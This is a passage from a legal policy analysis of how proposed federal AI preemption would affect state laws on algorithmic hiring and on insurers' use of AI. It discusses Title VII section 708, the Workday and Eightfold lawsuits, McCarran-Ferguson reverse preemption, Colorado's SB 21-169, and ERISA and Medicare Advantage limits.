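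The states' best reply is *California Federal Savings v. Guerra* (1987). Lillian Garland, a receptionist at a California bank, took leave when she had a baby. When she returned, the bank told her it had filled her job. California law entitled her to up to four months' unpaid leave and, in most cases, to return to the same job. The bank argued that this required it to favour pregnant women over other workers who could not work for medical reasons, and that Title VII forbade this.

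The Supreme Court upheld the California law 6 to 3. Justice Marshall reasoned that Congress had set a floor for the treatment of pregnant workers and that states could do more. The law also did not force the bank to treat other workers worse, since the bank could offer them the same leave. Justice Scalia, relying on section 708 alone, voted to uphold the law because it did not require or permit the bank to refuse equal treatment to others.

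That reasoning protects most of the hiring laws. An employer whose software favours men can stop using it, remove a factor that has little to do with the job, or buy a better product, and can make any of these changes for all applicants. Even in *Ricci*, the Supreme Court accepted that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. A state law that leaves these choices open does not require an employer to adjust anyone's score by race. It may create pressure to do so, but that does not bring it under section 708, which refers to laws that require or permit discrimination.

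Local Law 144 is the easiest to defend because it only requires employers to measure and publish. It sets no minimum ratio, which makes it a weak safeguard but safe from this challenge. Colorado's notices and human reviews do not depend on race. Illinois's HB 3773 is more exposed because it bans discriminatory effects without spelling out a defence for practices that a business needs. If courts allowed no such defence, employers would have a stronger reason to balance their results by race. Illinois could avoid the problem by interpreting "discrimination" in line with the rest of its Human Rights Act.

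Section 708 would not protect a state rule that ordered employers to raise women's scores until their impact ratio reached 0.8, because Congress banned such adjustments in 1991. Colorado's repealed exemption for using AI to increase diversity was a closer case. Opponents could say it permitted racial preferences, while the state could answer that declining to punish a practice under one statute does not authorise it under another.

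Even where the exception applies, it is a weak basis for express preemption. Section 708 withdraws protection only from a small group of state laws that would conflict with Title VII anyway, because an employer could not obey both. It does not ban any category of state law. The Justice Department's opinion does not change this, since it binds federal agencies but not the courts. The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue that the opinion misdescribes how employers and applicants prove their cases, in an essay summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). Even if the department were right that Title VII covers less, it would not follow that states are barred from covering more.

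Section 708 would not protect the states from a new AI statute, however, because it limits only the effect of Title VII. In *Shaw v. Delta Air Lines* (1983), New York's discrimination law conflicted with the broad preemption clause in the federal pension statute, but that statute also provided that it would not impair other federal laws. Title VII relies on state agencies to handle many complaints first, so the Supreme Court let New York enforce its law against practices that Title VII also banned, though not against practices that were lawful under Title VII. *Shaw* suggests that if Congress put the same provision in an AI statute, states could keep at least the part of their discrimination law that matches the federal law.

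### *Mobley v. Workday*

Discrimination laws already apply to hiring software. The most important test is a lawsuit against Workday, which supplies software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued in 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and every employer had rejected him.

Workday answered that it was only a software company and had not rejected anyone. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal trial court in San Francisco let claims under federal discrimination law go ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. She reasoned that when employers hand over applicant screening to a company, that company can be liable for how it screens. In May 2025 she let applicants aged 40 and over join the age-discrimination claim as a group.

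Workday must also face claims under California law (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, June 2026). Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* explains that the claims were sufficiently connected to California because the company has its headquarters there. If other courts agree, California's discrimination law could protect applicants for jobs elsewhere when the vendor is based in California. Companies would probably cite that as an example of one state regulating the whole country.

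On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the group pursuing age claims, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to reject the wider classes the plaintiffs want for race, sex, age and disability claims. The judge will hear both requests on March 9, 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). No court has decided whether the software discriminated.

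Workday argues that each employer chose which features to switch on, and that people made the final decisions. It also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison is weak on its own because most applications to any employer end in rejection or silence. The relevant question is whether older applicants fared worse where the features were on.

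Workday's other points are more serious for the plaintiffs. A person belongs to the age group only if Workday's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them, and the company says there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the parties exchanged do not include it.

A general ban on discrimination may not be enough, because applicants seldom know that software has scored them and cannot calculate a selection rate without data on who applied. They would learn about the score from the notice Colorado requires, and an audit like New York City's would provide some of the data, although the city's law does not cover age. If Congress preempted these notice and audit requirements but kept the general ban, applicants could still sue but would have much less of the evidence they need to win.

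### The credit-reporting suit against Eightfold

In a second lawsuit, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in January 2026, two job applicants are trying to obtain that information through credit-reporting law. Eightfold sells software that scores candidates for employers. The applicants argue that these scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), so Eightfold and its customers owed them the same protections that people get when they undergo a background check. This claim does not require them to prove that the scores are biased.

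Under the FCRA, an employer must tell an applicant that it plans to obtain a consumer report and get written permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, it must provide a copy and a summary of the person's rights. The applicant can then dispute mistakes, and the company that prepared the report must investigate. The FCRA would thus give applicants much of the protection in Colorado's law, along with a right to sue.

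A precedent in California, where Eightfold is based, makes the theory harder to argue. In *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019), the Ninth Circuit held that the mortgage company Fannie Mae was not a consumer reporting agency merely because lenders used its software to assess borrowers. The lenders evaluated the information, and Fannie Mae only supplied the software. Eightfold can make the same argument if it processes only what applicants and employers give it. The plaintiffs say it also gathers information about applicants from elsewhere, which would make it more like a credit bureau. Eightfold has denied collecting data from social media.

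The federal government no longer supports the plaintiffs' view. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that hiring scores from outside companies could be consumer reports, but it withdrew that guidance in May 2025. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, October 2026) still listed the case among those testing how far existing law covers AI hiring tools.

A ruling that hiring scores are consumer reports would give applicants stronger federal rights, but they might lose some state ones. The FCRA's list of preempted subjects includes the duties of companies that reject people because of a consumer report. An employer could therefore argue that the FCRA displaces Colorado's 30-day explanation for rejected applicants.

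### Which duties a broad clause would catch

The hiring laws impose several kinds of duties, and a federal clause might preempt some and leave others in force. The table compares the broad House moratorium of 2025 with the development-only clause in section 121 of the Great American AI Act.

| Duty | Kind of law | Under the 2025 moratorium | Under section 121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ban on job discrimination | Generally applicable | Survives | Survives |
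| Illinois's ban on discriminatory AI | Deployment | Uncertain | Survives |
| Notice to applicants | Deployment | Preempted | Survives |
| Human review | Deployment | Preempted | Survives |
| Bias audit by the employer | Deployment | Preempted | Probably survives |
| Vendor documentation | Partly development | Preempted | Uncertain |

Both main lawsuits could continue under either clause. Most of Mobley's claims and the main claims against Eightfold rest on federal law, which a ban on state laws would not affect. California's discrimination statute covers every method of choosing workers, so it is generally applicable. The 2025 regulations are more vulnerable to preemption because they name automated systems, but a court could still apply the statute to the same software.

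The Illinois ban is harder to classify. Illinois could argue that HB 3773 is generally applicable because it only applies an existing rule to AI. An employer would answer that the legislature had no reason to pass a separate provision for AI unless it added something to that rule.

A requirement that employers audit their hiring tools for bias should survive section 121, even if it leads some vendors to retrain their models, because the auditor tests a tool already on the market and the duty falls on the company using it. The duty most vulnerable to preemption is vendor documentation under Colorado's SB 26-189. It requires developers to describe the categories of data they used in training, much like California's AB 2013, which the sponsors of section 121 wanted to preempt. Bullock expects section 121 to preempt all of SB 26-189. That goes too far, because the notices, explanations and reviews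 required of employers all concern how they use the software. Colorado can even defend the documentation duty on the same grounds that California could use to defend AB 2013.

Losing the documentation requirement would still weaken the rest of the law. An employer must tell a rejected applicant about the software and its data only to the extent that the vendor has supplied the information. If vendors no longer had to supply it, the duty to explain would survive, but many explanations would become vague. An employer that wanted to give better explanations would have to negotiate for the information in its contract with the vendor, and a small business may have little bargaining power.

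The July text of the FRONTIER Act would leave all of these duties in place. Under a broader preemption clause, a state's safest course would be to stop singling out software. The industry can fairly complain that Local Law 144 makes employers publish impact ratios for their software but not for their human recruiters, who may be just as biased. A state could address this complaint by requiring large employers to calculate selection rates for every hiring method, as federal guidelines have encouraged since 1978. The law would cover interviews, written tests and algorithms. It would cost employers more, but because it would be generally applicable, even the 2025 moratorium would probably not have blocked it.

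## Laws on insurers' use of algorithms

A state insurance law is safer from federal preemption when it deals specifically with insurance, whereas a state can protect a hiring law by applying it to every method of choosing workers. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, state insurance law prevails over federal statutes that do not specifically relate to insurance, a rule known as reverse preemption.

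The Supreme Court held in 1869 that insurance was not interstate commerce, which left its regulation to the states. The Court overturned that ruling in 1944, which exposed state insurance law to general federal business statutes. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents the states' chief insurance regulators, then proposed the bill that became the McCarran-Ferguson Act, according to the NAIC's *McCarran-Ferguson Act* (2024).

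### How reverse preemption works

Under the act, courts may not read a federal statute to "invalidate, impair, or supersede" a state law enacted to regulate the business of insurance, unless the federal statute "specifically relates to the business of insurance". A state relying on this rule must win on three points, and the Supreme Court has explained each in a separate case.

**Does the federal statute specifically relate to insurance?** In *Barnett Bank v. Nelson* (1996), Florida ordered a national bank to stop selling insurance through an agency in a small town. A 1916 federal statute expressly allowed national banks to sell insurance in towns of up to 5,000 people. All nine justices ruled for the bank, because a statute that permits banks to sell insurance specifically relates to insurance. Justice Breyer explained that the McCarran-Ferguson Act mainly protects states from "inadvertent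 federal intrusion", such as a federal statute that describes an activity in general terms and happens to include insurance.

**Did the state enact its law to regulate the business of insurance?** *Treasury v. Fabe* (1993) arose after an Ohio insurance company became insolvent. A federal statute gave the United States first claim on an insolvent debtor's assets, but Ohio law put policyholders, employees and general creditors ahead of it. The Supreme Court held 5 to 4 that a state law meets this test if its "end, intention, or aim" is to control the business of insurance. Ohio's preference for policyholders met the test because it helps ensure that insurers keep their promises. Its preference for employees and general creditors did not, so the United States came ahead of them. Courts can therefore uphold one part of a state insurance law and find another part preempted.

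**Would the federal statute impair the state law?** In *Humana v. Forsyth* (1999), Nevada patients said their insurer had promised to pay 80 percent of their hospital charges but had secretly negotiated discounts for itself, leaving them to pay more than their share. They sued under a federal racketeering statute that allows triple damages. Humana argued that those damages would impair Nevada's insurance law, which had its own penalties. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. A federal statute impairs state insurance law if it directly conflicts with it, frustrates a declared state policy or interferes with the state's system of regulation, and the racketeering statute did none of these.

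Under *Humana*, reverse preemption would not excuse insurers from a new federal AI duty that merely added to state ones. It would matter if Congress tried to stop states from enforcing the duties they impose on insurers.

The McCarran-Ferguson Act also weakens most of the executive branch's options. Birrane (2025), in *What Trump Order Limiting State AI Regs Means for Insurers*, expects the December 2025 executive order to have little effect on state rules confined to AI in the business of insurance. The FTC's position is especially weak because its statute applies to insurance only where state law does not regulate the business. In 1958 the Supreme Court relied on that provision to stop the FTC from policing insurers' advertising in states that already did so. The agency's proposed statement on AI accuracy is therefore a poor basis for challenging an insurance rule.

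The dormant Commerce Clause, which xAI invoked against Colorado's general AI law, would not help insurers challenge state insurance laws either. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Dec. 2025 Executive Order on AI and Implications for State Insurance Regulation* (2026) cites a 1981 Supreme Court decision holding that the McCarran-Ferguson Act removed all Commerce Clause limits on state regulation of insurance. Other constitutional limits still apply. In 1985 the Court ruled against Alabama on equal-protection grounds for taxing out-of-state insurers more heavily simply to favour local ones. Sullivan & Cromwell warns that state duties to prevent discriminatory effects in insurance could face an equal-protection challenge like the one the Justice Department brought in Colorado.

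### Colorado's SB 21-169

Colorado's *Senate Bill 21-169* (2021) was among the first state laws to deal directly with bias in insurers' algorithms. It bars insurers from using outside data about consumers, or algorithms and predictive models that rely on such data, in a way that unfairly discriminates by race, sex, religion, disability or several other characteristics. Outside data includes credit scores, social media habits, purchases and court records. The ban applies to marketing, underwriting (deciding whom to cover), pricing and claims.

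Insurers must treat people differently to price risk, so the law does not prohibit every disparity. A practice is unfair if the data or model correlates with a protected characteristic and produces a disproportionately negative outcome for people who share it, and if that outcome goes further than its "reasonable correlation" with insurance factors such as losses and costs would justify. For example, if a car insurer's model set premiums 20 percent higher on average for Black drivers, although their claims cost only 5 percent more, it would probably violate the law. If their claims also cost 20 percent more, the insurer would have a strong defence. New York City's impact ratios, by contrast, compare selection rates without accounting for business reasons that might explain the difference.

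The law leaves the details to the state's insurance commissioner, who must write rules for each type of insurance. The first rules covered life insurers from November 2023, and the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) extended them to car and health insurers in October 2025. An insurer that uses outside data must keep an up-to-date inventory of its data sources and models, monitor how the models perform, and give people enough information to respond to an unfavourable decision. Its board or a board committee must oversee this work. When a health insurer uses such a model in refusing to authorise care, a medical provider acting for the insurer must take ultimate responsibility for the refusal.

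These duties apply even if the insurer buys its models from another company. The insurer must document how it chooses and supervises vendors and produce any information the regulator needs. If an insurer does not comply, Colorado can fine it or suspend its licence, which is a much stronger threat than New York City's fines for a missing hiring audit.

Five years after Colorado's law passed, insurers have extensive paperwork duties, but the state still lacks the rules on which its ban on biased models depends. The commissioner must set out how insurers can test whether their models discriminate. The state published a draft in September 2023 and had not updated it two years later, according to Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025). In June 2026 it reissued a bulletin that excuses insurers from describing such tests in their annual reports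 until the state adopts testing rules (ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*).

This is difficult partly because insurers generally do not know their customers' race, and SB 21-169 does not require them to ask. The draft would have required insurers to estimate race from names and addresses. Debevoise objects that this introduces a significant error rate. Such errors could hide a real disparity by mixing members of different groups, or exaggerate one if they are related to where people live. They matter less when comparing large groups than when making a decision about one person, so they justify reporting uncertainty but not avoiding testing.

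The public also learns less than it would from New York City's audits. Documents that insurers give the regulator are confidential, and people who sue an insurer cannot use them as evidence. This probably makes insurers more candid with the regulator, but customers must rely on the regulator to act.

### How Colorado's general AI law treats insurers

SB 26-189, Colorado's general law on automated decisions, largely exempts insurers. An insurer subject to the 2021 law automatically complies with the new one "in the practice of insurance". The exemption does not cover an insurer's own hiring, so job applicants it rejects have the same rights as any other applicant.

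The 2021 law covers most personal insurance, including home insurance, so a home insurer appears to comply with SB 26-189 automatically. But the detailed rules so far cover only life, car and health insurers. A Coloradan refused home insurance by an algorithm may therefore have no right to the explanation and human review that a rejected tenant could request. SB 26-189 lets the insurance commissioner adopt rules on notices to consumers, which could close part of this gap.

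In August 2026, Michael Conway, Colorado's insurance commissioner, said insurers had resisted the 2021 law but were later "exceptionally happy" to have it because it kept them under a regulator they knew (Ross, 2026, in *NAIC summer 2026*).

The exemption also protects Colorado's insurance rules from preemption. SB 21-169 is in the state's insurance code and deals only with insurance, so a company would have little basis for arguing that it falls outside the exemption. If Colorado had regulated insurers only through SB 26-189, a company could have argued that the legislature aimed to regulate automated decisions, not insurance. Colorado could have replied that the insurance provisions still qualified, since *Fabe* allows judges to consider parts of a law separately.

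### The NAIC's bulletin and examinations

Most states that regulate insurers' AI have relied on a model bulletin that the NAIC adopted in December 2023. By May 1, 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted it (NAIC, 2026). California, Colorado, New York and Texas have issued their own rules or guidance.

The bulletin directs insurers to adopt and maintain a documented programme for their use of AI, as Selarnick and McKeon (2025) explain in *The Implications and Scope of the NAIC Model Bulletin*. Regulators expect the programme to cover governance, testing and the supervision of vendors. The bulletin mostly sets out how existing laws apply to AI. Connecticut's version, the state Insurance Department's *Bulletin MC-25*, relies partly on the state's ban on unfair insurance practices, which applies whether a person or a computer wrongly refuses a claim.

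The bulletin is weaker than Colorado's rules but harder to preempt, because it is guidance. An insurer that ignores it has not necessarily broken any law, so a regulator would usually have to show that the insurer violated an underlying statute. But those statutes are generally applicable, and the 2025 moratorium would have left most of them in force. Reverse preemption protects a "law enacted by any State", and an insurer could argue that a regulator's guidance is not one. The state would then rely on the statute that the guidance explains.

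In 2026 the NAIC worked on turning these expectations into questions for examiners. Twelve states tested its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, which regulators can use when they examine an insurer's finances or its treatment of customers. Ross reported that the pilot would run through September. The NAIC has since broadened the pilot, according to Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*.

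The NAIC has not adopted a model law on AI, which states could enact as binding legislation. Conway wants one and warned that if insurance regulators do not act, "somebody else will fill that void". Connecticut is considering more demanding rules. *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026) reported on December 4 that, besides the testing, insurers there would need a way to halt unauthorised AI actions.

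### Colorado's rules under the 2025 moratorium

The House moratorium would have covered most of Colorado's SB 21-169. The law defines an algorithm as a computational process that "informs human decision making in insurance practices", which closely matches the moratorium's definition of an automated decision system. The moratorium's exception for generally applicable laws would not have protected the law's rules on models, because they single out algorithms that use outside data and mostly exempt traditional underwriting. The exception would probably have protected a separate clause that bans unfair discrimination in any insurance practice, whatever method the insurer uses.

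Colorado could still have invoked reverse preemption for the rest. The moratorium covered AI in general and did not specifically address insurance. Colorado enacted its rules to control how insurers price policies, choose customers and pay claims, which are central parts of the insurance business. A ban on enforcing those rules would plainly have impaired them. On this analysis, Colorado could have kept enforcing its rules on insurers' models while the moratorium suspended similar rules for employers.

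Insurers would have had a serious reply, that the McCarran-Ferguson Act is an ordinary statute and a later Congress can override it. The moratorium covered "any law" in its field and listed exceptions, none of them for insurance. In *Rowe*, the case on cigarette deliveries, the Supreme Court refused to add a public-health exception to a similar list. But a separate federal statute protects Colorado's insurance laws, whereas none protected Maine's health laws, and courts are reluctant to find that Congress has repealed a statute without mentioning it. A broad AI law that happened to include insurers' software would also closely match the inadvertent intrusion that Breyer described. Colorado would probably have won, although the case might have taken years.

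The Senate version was more dangerous for insurance regulators because a state that took the federal money would have agreed to stop enforcing its AI laws. It could not easily have argued, then, that a federal statute was impairing them.

If Congress mentions insurance, the state may lose the protection of reverse preemption. The outcome would then depend on what Congress wrote about it.

| What the federal AI clause provides about insurance | Would Colorado's rules on pricing models survive? | Reason |
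|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Probably | Reverse preemption protects them |
| Lists insurance among the decisions it covers | Probably not | The clause specifically relates to insurance |
| Saves only state laws on insurers' licences and solvency | Probably not | Congress considered insurance and left pricing out of the exception |
| Saves all state laws regulating the business of insurance | Yes | The exception covers them |

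Many AI bills, including SB 26-189, define important decisions with a list such as employment, housing, lending and insurance. If a federal moratorium copied that list, a company could argue that the moratorium specifically related to insurance. A state would answer that one word in a definition is not specific enough. The company would have the better argument, because Congress would have deliberately included "insurance" in a list of preempted subjects.

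A partial exception carries a similar risk and might leave insurance regulators worse off than no exception at all. They might welcome a clause that saved their power to license insurers and keep them solvent, but a court could take it as proof that Congress meant to preempt everything else.

Reverse preemption could also resolve some of the drafting problems in the 2026 bills. Section 121 of the Great American AI Act protects anyone who develops a model, which could include an insurer that trains its own pricing software. Colorado requires such an insurer to document how it designs and tests the model, so the insurer could argue that the state is regulating development. Unless Congress named insurance in the final text, Colorado could answer that its rule prevails because its purpose is to control insurance pricing. The same answer would protect a state duty to report the theft of a pricing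 model, which could otherwise be preempted under the FRONTIER Act's loose definition of incidents.

### Vendors and the edge of the "business of insurance"

Reverse preemption protects laws regulating the business of insurance, which does not include everything insurance companies do. Eversheds Sutherland's *Trump’s AI Order and McCarran Ferguson*, published on JD Supra, warns that this protection may not cover laws on insurers' use of AI for human resources, procurement, fraud detection or marketing. Courts have also held that some arrangements between insurers and outside suppliers are not part of the business of insurance.

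The leading case on suppliers is *Union Labor Life v. Pireno* (1982). An insurer asked a committee of chiropractors to advise whether other chiropractors' treatments and fees were reasonable. The Supreme Court held that using the committee in this way was not the business of insurance. It considered whether the practice spread policyholders' risk, was an integral part of the relationship between insurer and policyholder, and was limited to companies in the insurance industry. A vendor of claims software could argue that it is like the committee, since it also sells advice to insurers and doesn't insure anyone.

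JD Supra applies those three factors to reverse preemption, but *Pireno* concerned a different part of the McCarran-Ferguson Act, the antitrust exemption for the business of insurance. In *Fabe*, the Supreme Court said the provision protecting state laws is broader because it covers laws whose purpose is to regulate insurance. The Court also held that performing an insurance contract is part of the business of insurance, so a rule on how insurers decide claims should qualify for protection even if a vendor supplies the software.

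The two tests are easy to confuse. In a 2023 case, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia found that both sides' briefs had used the wrong standard for deciding whether reverse preemption saved a West Virginia insurance statute from the Airline Deregulation Act.

The Supreme Court said in 1969 that selling and advertising policies are part of the business of insurance, so the warning about marketing is too strong. Human resources is a clearer example of an activity outside that business. Reverse preemption would not protect a state rule on the software an insurer uses to hire accountants.

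Colorado mostly avoids the vendor problem by putting every duty on the insurer. If a vendor refuses to explain its model, the state can act against the insurer for using it. A state's authority would be less certain if it required vendors themselves to register and submit to examinations. A vendor that sells the same risk-scoring model to banks, landlords and insurers could argue that it is in the software business rather than insurance. The state could reply that it regulates the model only when insurers use it, and that states have long licensed the organisations that calculate expected losses for insurers. The state's argument is good under *Fabe*, but a rule addressed to insurers is less likely to raise the question.

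### California's SB 1120 and employer health plans

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, limits how health insurers use AI to decide whether treatment is medically necessary. The software must use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and may not rely only on group data. It may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed health professional competent in the relevant field may decide whether care is medically necessary.

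The law should be fairly safe from a general AI moratorium because deciding whether to pay a claim is a central part of performing an insurance contract. California would have had another defence in 2025, because the House moratorium exempted provisions that carry criminal penalties, and a health plan that wilfully breaks the law commits a crime.

But older federal law already prevents California from protecting many patients. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), the pension statute in *Shaw*, also covers private employers' health benefits. It preempts state laws that "relate to" those benefits, except laws that regulate insurance. In 2002 the Supreme Court relied on that exception to uphold an Illinois law that let patients ask an independent doctor to review their health plan's refusal to pay for treatment. SB 1120, which also governs who decides medical necessity,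 should qualify for the same exception.

The exception does not help employees whose employer pays medical claims out of its own funds. ERISA bars states from treating such a self-funded plan as an insurance company. In *FMC Corp. v. Holliday* (1990), the Supreme Court held that this rule exempts self-funded plans from state insurance law. Most workers with employer health coverage are in such plans, but many do not know it because their employer often hires a familiar insurance company to process claims.

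Two Californians could therefore have cards from the same insurer and have their claims checked by the same software, but SB 1120 would protect only one of them. For an employee of a small firm that buys insurance, a health professional must make any decision that treatment is unnecessary. California cannot impose that requirement on a large employer's self-funded plan. An employee in that plan would depend on ERISA, which requires a fair review of refused claims, and on whether the insurer chose to use the same procedure for all its customers.

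Even workers with insured coverage have limited remedies. In *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004), patients sued for damages under a Texas law after their health plans refused to pay for care, and the Supreme Court held that ERISA preempted their claims. A worker injured because software wrongly delayed her treatment can usually sue for the benefit but not for the harm the delay caused. California's regulators can enforce SB 1120 against her insurer, so the safeguard survives mainly through public enforcement.

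### Medicare Advantage and the *Lokken* case

Federal law displaces even more state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run for older and disabled people under contract with the federal government. Federal standards for these plans supersede any state law "with respect to" them except laws on licensing and solvency, so most state insurance law falls outside the exception. Reverse preemption does not protect those state laws because the Medicare statute specifically relates to insurance.

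The main test of how this affects AI is *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*. Patients and the families of deceased patients sued the insurer in Minnesota in 2023. They alleged that it had used an algorithm called nH Predict, developed by its subsidiary naviHealth, to override doctors' judgment and cut off payment for care after hospital stays.

In February 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2025), in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, dismissed most of the patients' case against UnitedHealth. AGG's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit* explains that the patients could not rely on state laws against unfair insurance practices and unfair competition, because the federal standards left no part of these coverage decisions to the states. According to Pappas (2025), a lawyer for UnitedHealth, the two surviving claims were breach of contract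 and breach of the contract's implied duty of good faith.

Those claims survived because the court could compare UnitedHealth's conduct with its own plan documents, without deciding whether Medicare should have covered the care. The documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, and the patients argued that an algorithm had made them instead. DLA Piper (2025) thinks this reasoning makes possible similar lawsuits that challenge only whether an insurer's use of AI matches its contract.

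This legal route is limited, because an insurer could rewrite its documents to promise less, and a state could not use its insurance law to make the insurer promise more. The patients still have to prove their allegations, but they have gained access to evidence that regulators rarely make public. On March 9, 2026, a magistrate judge largely sided with them and ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*).

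Since 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage plans to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances and to have a qualified health professional review any refusal on medical-necessity grounds. These rules resemble SB 1120 in substance. California passed its own net-neutrality law after the FCC repealed the federal rules, but it could not do the same for Medicare Advantage patients if a future administration weakened their protections.

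### What insurance regulators want from Congress

The NAIC opposes federal preemption of state rules on insurers' AI. In a December 2025 letter to congressional leaders, it objected that earlier drafts of a moratorium defined AI so broadly that they covered ordinary spreadsheet calculations (NAIC, 2025). Such a moratorium could have stopped regulators from reviewing how insurers set premiums even where no AI was involved. The 2025 House text was broad enough to support this complaint.

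The NAIC told Congress that reverse preemption would defeat a general moratorium but still asked, at a minimum, for an explicit exception for insurance. Without one, insurers would not know which rules they had to follow until the courts ruled, and an insurer facing a costly state examination would have a reason to sue. State legislators who specialise in insurance made a similar appeal to the McCarran-Ferguson Act in April 2026, in NCOIL's *Resolution Affirming U.S. State-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Insurance* (2026).

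The NAIC's claim that states already supervise AI effectively is less convincing. In the March briefing *Artificial Intelligence and State Insurance Regulation*, Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne (2026) argued that existing insurance laws apply whether people, algorithms or vendors make the decisions. That is true, but it does not show that regulators can detect violations. About half the states have not adopted the bulletin, Colorado has no final method for testing bias, and the NAIC's examination questions were still in a pilot this year. These weaknesses would support a minimum federal standard for testing insurers' models, but not a moratorium.

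If Congress does write an exception, it should cover all state regulation of insurers, including the data and models they buy from vendors. It could also provide that nothing in the AI statute limits the McCarran-Ferguson Act, so that states would not lose their older protection because the statute mentions insurance. Congress did something similar in 1999, when it let banks and insurers combine and declared in the same statute that the McCarran-Ferguson Act remained the law of the United States.
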